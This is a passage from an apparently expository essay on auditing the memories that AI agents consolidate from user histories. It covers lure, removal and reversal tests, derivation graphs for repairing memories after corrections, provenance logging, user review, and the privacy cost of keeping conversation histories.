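Suppose the experimenter writes 100 histories about invoices and 100 about a hospital's shift plan, matched in length and layout and with no occupation mentioned. After consolidation, the experimenter searches every store for a statement that the user works in accounting. In an invented result, 12 of the first 100 stores contain one, against three of the second 100. The difference and its 95% interval are

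0.09 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 100) = 0.09 ± 0.07

so the suggestion adds somewhere between 2 and 16 points. That would pass the excess test, but only just. Counting nurses in the same 200 stores gives a second comparison, with lure and control swapped. "May work in accounting" deserves a separate count, because it could be a reasonable inference.

The experimenter knows which claim to look for, so people can do the counting with the help of a text search. Using a verifier as weak as Qwen to count would widen the interval to about 61 points either side. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a similar problem. Correcting two conditions separately for a judge's errors gave an interval of −14.6 to +19.7 points for their difference.

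Existing lure tests of agents don't seem to use ordinary work histories with matched controls. Zou put word lists into an assistant's conversations and found no accepted lures. *eMEM* (2026) describes a memory for robots and tests it with objects that suit a simulated room but aren't in it. On 19 questions about these lures, the full system scored 84.2% and a simpler memory that only searched by meaning scored 57.9%. The difference is about five questions and could easily be chance. *eMEM* attributes the higher score to the general descriptions that the system writes during consolidation, but none of its three comparisons switches off consolidation alone. A version without word matching also scored slightly higher than the full system.

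In the same paper, the robot also answered questions about whether it had seen various objects, after delays of up to a simulated year. Half of the questions were about objects that appeared only in other scenes. The robot wrongly said yes to about 15.5% of these at every delay, often because of near-synonyms such as "key chain" for "keys". It also kept recognizing the objects it had seen, so no detail had faded, and the constant error rate can't show whether losing detail leads to more false memories.

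### Removing the evidence

In a removal test, the experimenter rebuilds the memory store without the episodes that might have led to an existing belief, then checks whether the belief comes back. Liu and Zhao removed evidence to test a verifier, but no published study seems to have rebuilt an agent's memory in this way, so the test is a proposal.

An agent might write the memory "The user is European" after three corrections of invoice dates. To audit this memory, the experimenter copies the history and replaces the corrections in the copy with neutral messages of the same length. The experimenter must also remove any running summary or older memory based on the corrections, since it could reintroduce the idea. The agent then consolidates each version ten times, because a model's memories vary from run to run.

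If the belief appears in eight of ten runs with the corrections and in none without them, the corrections prompted it. If it still appears in seven runs without them, something else prompted it, perhaps a price in euros or an example in the developer's instructions. The experimenter can then remove those as well, and if the belief still appears after everything relevant is gone, it is a standing guess.

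Removing episodes one at a time can make it look as if none of them matters. If the agent would infer the preference for DD/MM/YYYY from any two of the three corrections, deleting one changes nothing, so the experimenter has to remove episodes in groups.

Even a clear result shows only what influenced the belief. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, separates influence from support because a tool's output can affect a decision without justifying it. The date corrections may well have caused the belief "is European", but they don't support it.

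### Reversing a stereotype

In a reversal test, the experimenter writes many pairs of histories that differ only in who does what. For example, in one history a man mentions that he is a surgeon and that his wife looks after their twins at home. In the other, she is the surgeon and he looks after the twins. The experimenter then counts how many of the resulting memories have the roles swapped.

If the agent swaps them equally often in both versions, it is probably confusing two people, as it confused Tim's violin and piano. If it makes 11 such errors per 100 when the record contradicts the stereotype and 2 when it fits, general knowledge is the better explanation. (These numbers are invented too.) The details should be only mildly unusual. The model might pay extra attention to a startling one, as Bower's readers sometimes did to departures from routine, and the test would then miss errors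 about more ordinary facts.

This test is also a proposal, but similar tests have been published. Zahraei and colleagues reversed the central claims of documents and examined the summaries. Tran and colleagues changed the question instead of the history. In one case, an agent's remembered arithmetic problems had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling. On a new problem that called for no doubling, the agent answered 122, even though it recognized that the correct answer was 61. That pattern came from the remembered problems, whereas a reversal test is meant to find patterns from the model's training.

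### When an episode turns out to be wrong

A store also needs upkeep, because correcting one episode can undermine memories written months later. A derivation graph has a point for every episode and memory, and an arrow from each source to whatever the agent derived from it. When a user corrects an episode, software follows the arrows to find the memories that may need repair. The idea goes back to truth maintenance systems, programs from the 1970s that withdrew a belief when its justification failed.

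Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured the effect of leaving outdated conclusions in memory. Their assistant received 24 facts about an invented supply chain, six of them false, and stored yes-or-no conclusions that combined several facts. The correction for each false fact arrived 20 steps after the fact itself. The assistant answered 90.7% of 462 later questions correctly when the outdated conclusions stayed in memory alongside the corrected facts, and 99.6% when the outdated conclusions were removed.

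Some conclusions downstream of an error don't need repair. A conclusion that requires either A or B, for example, still holds if A turns out to be false but B is true. In the experiment, only about a quarter of the downstream conclusions were wrong after a correction.

Chae and colleagues then had a language model record only the sources that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, following these links reached about half of all downstream conclusions but 95% to 100% of the wrong ones. Following the same number of random links, with the same accuracy, reached about two-thirds of the wrong ones. The model's selection worked because it nearly always kept enough sources to guarantee the conclusion. As long as those sources still hold, changes to other sources can't overturn the conclusion.

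The result is a weaker reason to discard links than it seems. To rederive a conclusion, the assistant used every fact the rule required, including those missing from the links, so all of those facts still had to be retrievable from the store. The saving also disappeared in a public test where each answer depended on a chain of lookups and every link mattered. Few memories of a user follow from a strict logical rule, so it is seldom clear which facts would be "enough to guarantee" a preference or a habit.

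Other repair rules can be too lenient. The system in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) keeps a conclusion if one unaffected source remains, without checking that this source supports the whole conclusion. It keeps a plan with a destination and a budget even if the remaining source supports only the destination. It could also keep "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" after the job was found not to exist, as long as the message about the move was unaffected.

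Someone also has to identify which memories depend on which. In *PACMI* (2026), which treats agent memory as a truth maintenance system, human annotators supplied these links, and finding them in ordinary text remains future work. *TRACE* (2026) has a model propose which older statements a new observation might undermine, then check each proposal against the original observations. For example, a confirmed change of destination can cancel an itinerary, but a later chat about trains doesn't. Wang, Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguish candidate links from established support. None of the benchmarks in their catalog tests the whole chain from source to outcome.

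### One conversation counted three times

A graph can also show when an agent has counted the same evidence more than once. Suppose the agent starts with even odds that a user is moving to Berlin, and a conversation raises them to 3 to 1, or 75%. If the agent writes three summaries of that conversation and later treats them as separate evidence, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96%, even though it has learned nothing new. Arrows from all three summaries to the same conversation would reveal the mistake.

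*When Agents Need to Consolidate Memories* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes Memory-TCG, a system that several agents can share. The system keeps a log of events and attaches evidence identifiers to every entry. It separates derived relations, which follow from a recorded rule and source, from candidate relations, which rest on similar wording. Repetition and similarity are not enough to turn a candidate into a fact.

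In one comparison in the study, a simple policy that kept only the newest record on each topic lost every current decision, because a later mention of a decision replaced the decision itself. A second policy, which stopped later mentions from overwriting decisions, kept them all. The full Memory-TCG system did too, so the simple rule explains the gain. But the test data were artificial and had labels showing which records belonged together. On six pairs of statements without those labels, the system found only one of three real contradictions.

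Removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem either. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), Mem0 absorbed 67% of the entries that agents running on Gemma had tried to add, mostly by merging false claims with false beliefs already in the store. The store still held a false belief in 62% of the test set-ups, the same share as a store without deduplication.

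### What an auditor needs on file

These checks are possible only if the system saves certain things as it works:

- the original episodes, with their times and speakers;
- everything the model read when it wrote each memory, including older memories and instructions;
- the passages that it cited as support, kept separate from what it merely read;
- the model and prompt that it used;
- earlier versions of each memory, with the reason for every change.

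The record of what the model read is easy to produce automatically, but it is too broad, because much of the text that Mem0 reads during extraction may have no bearing on the resulting memory. *MemShift* (2026) points out that if a user withdraws permission to use a source, the system must identify which memories depend on it, and a list of what the model read only approximates that.

Some stores keep finer links. *Remembering Through Change* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes one for agents that handle images. If the price of a backpack changes between shopping sessions, the store links the price history to the individual facts, and each fact to the original conversation and picture. The system checks that the cited facts exist and contain at least two different values, which is a weaker test than checking that they support the history.

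The log also has to be trustworthy. Memory-TCG's log is meant to be append-only, but dos Santos Filho discloses that a repair routine can rewrite the whole file without a backup. Some older records carry agent names that the program filled in automatically, so those names aren't proof of who wrote the records. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found few systems with any reported protection against tampering.

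### Showing people the messages behind an inference

Users can catch errors that don't appear in any log. Monteiro and colleagues used their research tool to show 18 regular ChatGPT users the messages behind inferences about them, and the users rated 215 of these inferences. Each user chose six that stood out, and the tool added those it identified as most sensitive, so the ratings don't estimate accuracy across a whole history.

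Most people were more curious than upset. Their comfort with the tool's inferences averaged 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort averaged 1.74 for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. People rated 22 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one, the tool mistook a detail from a pasted job advertisement for a fact about the applicant, and in another it gave someone the wrong name. A link to the source makes such mistakes easy to diagnose.

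Participants were uncomfortable with another 15 inferences even though they were accurate. Correction doesn't help with these, and some participants wanted to restrict who could use them instead. Average comfort was 3.75 for use by the AI platform, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that act on the user's behalf.

User review is a good way to repair a memory store, but it undercounts the agent's guesses because users approve the ones that happen to be correct. For example, a user in Lyon would approve "is European", although the agent had only guessed it.

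### The cost of keeping every conversation

These checks all work best with the full history, which is the most sensitive data an assistant holds. It can include medical questions, quarrels and details about friends who never agreed to be recorded. A short memory such as "prefers morning meetings" would reveal far less if it leaked.

Keeping only the cited passages would reduce the exposure, but it would leave a developer unable to confirm memories whose support lay partly or wholly outside their citations. Those made up more than a quarter of the memories in Liu and Zhao's audit.

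Deleting the conversations doesn't make the memories private either. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works in *Always-On Agents* and found more research on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing it or giving it up. They describe one failure in which a deleted record survives in something derived from it. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) distinguishes marking a memory as invalid, which can leave its old evidence in place, from deleting it, which has to reach the source, everything derived from it and any cached copies. A derivation graph helps find all of these, but the graph is sensitive too, because an entry recording that the agent deleted a memory about a diagnosis still reveals that there was a diagnosis.

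As a reasonable compromise, the developer could keep conversations for a fixed period, such as 90 days, audit a random sample in that time, and then delete them. This would be enough to estimate the share of memories that are unsupported, but the developer would no longer have the conversations needed to rebuild a memory after a correction a year later. Storing the history on the user's own device would allow longer retention while exposing less of it to the company. However, outside auditors would need each user's permission, and the users who agree may differ from those who refuse.

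When the last evidence for a memory is deleted, the safest default is to delete the memory too, unless the user has confirmed it. An unconfirmed guess about someone's health is hard to challenge even when the conversation behind it is available. Once that conversation is deleted, neither the user nor the developer can find out where the guess came from.
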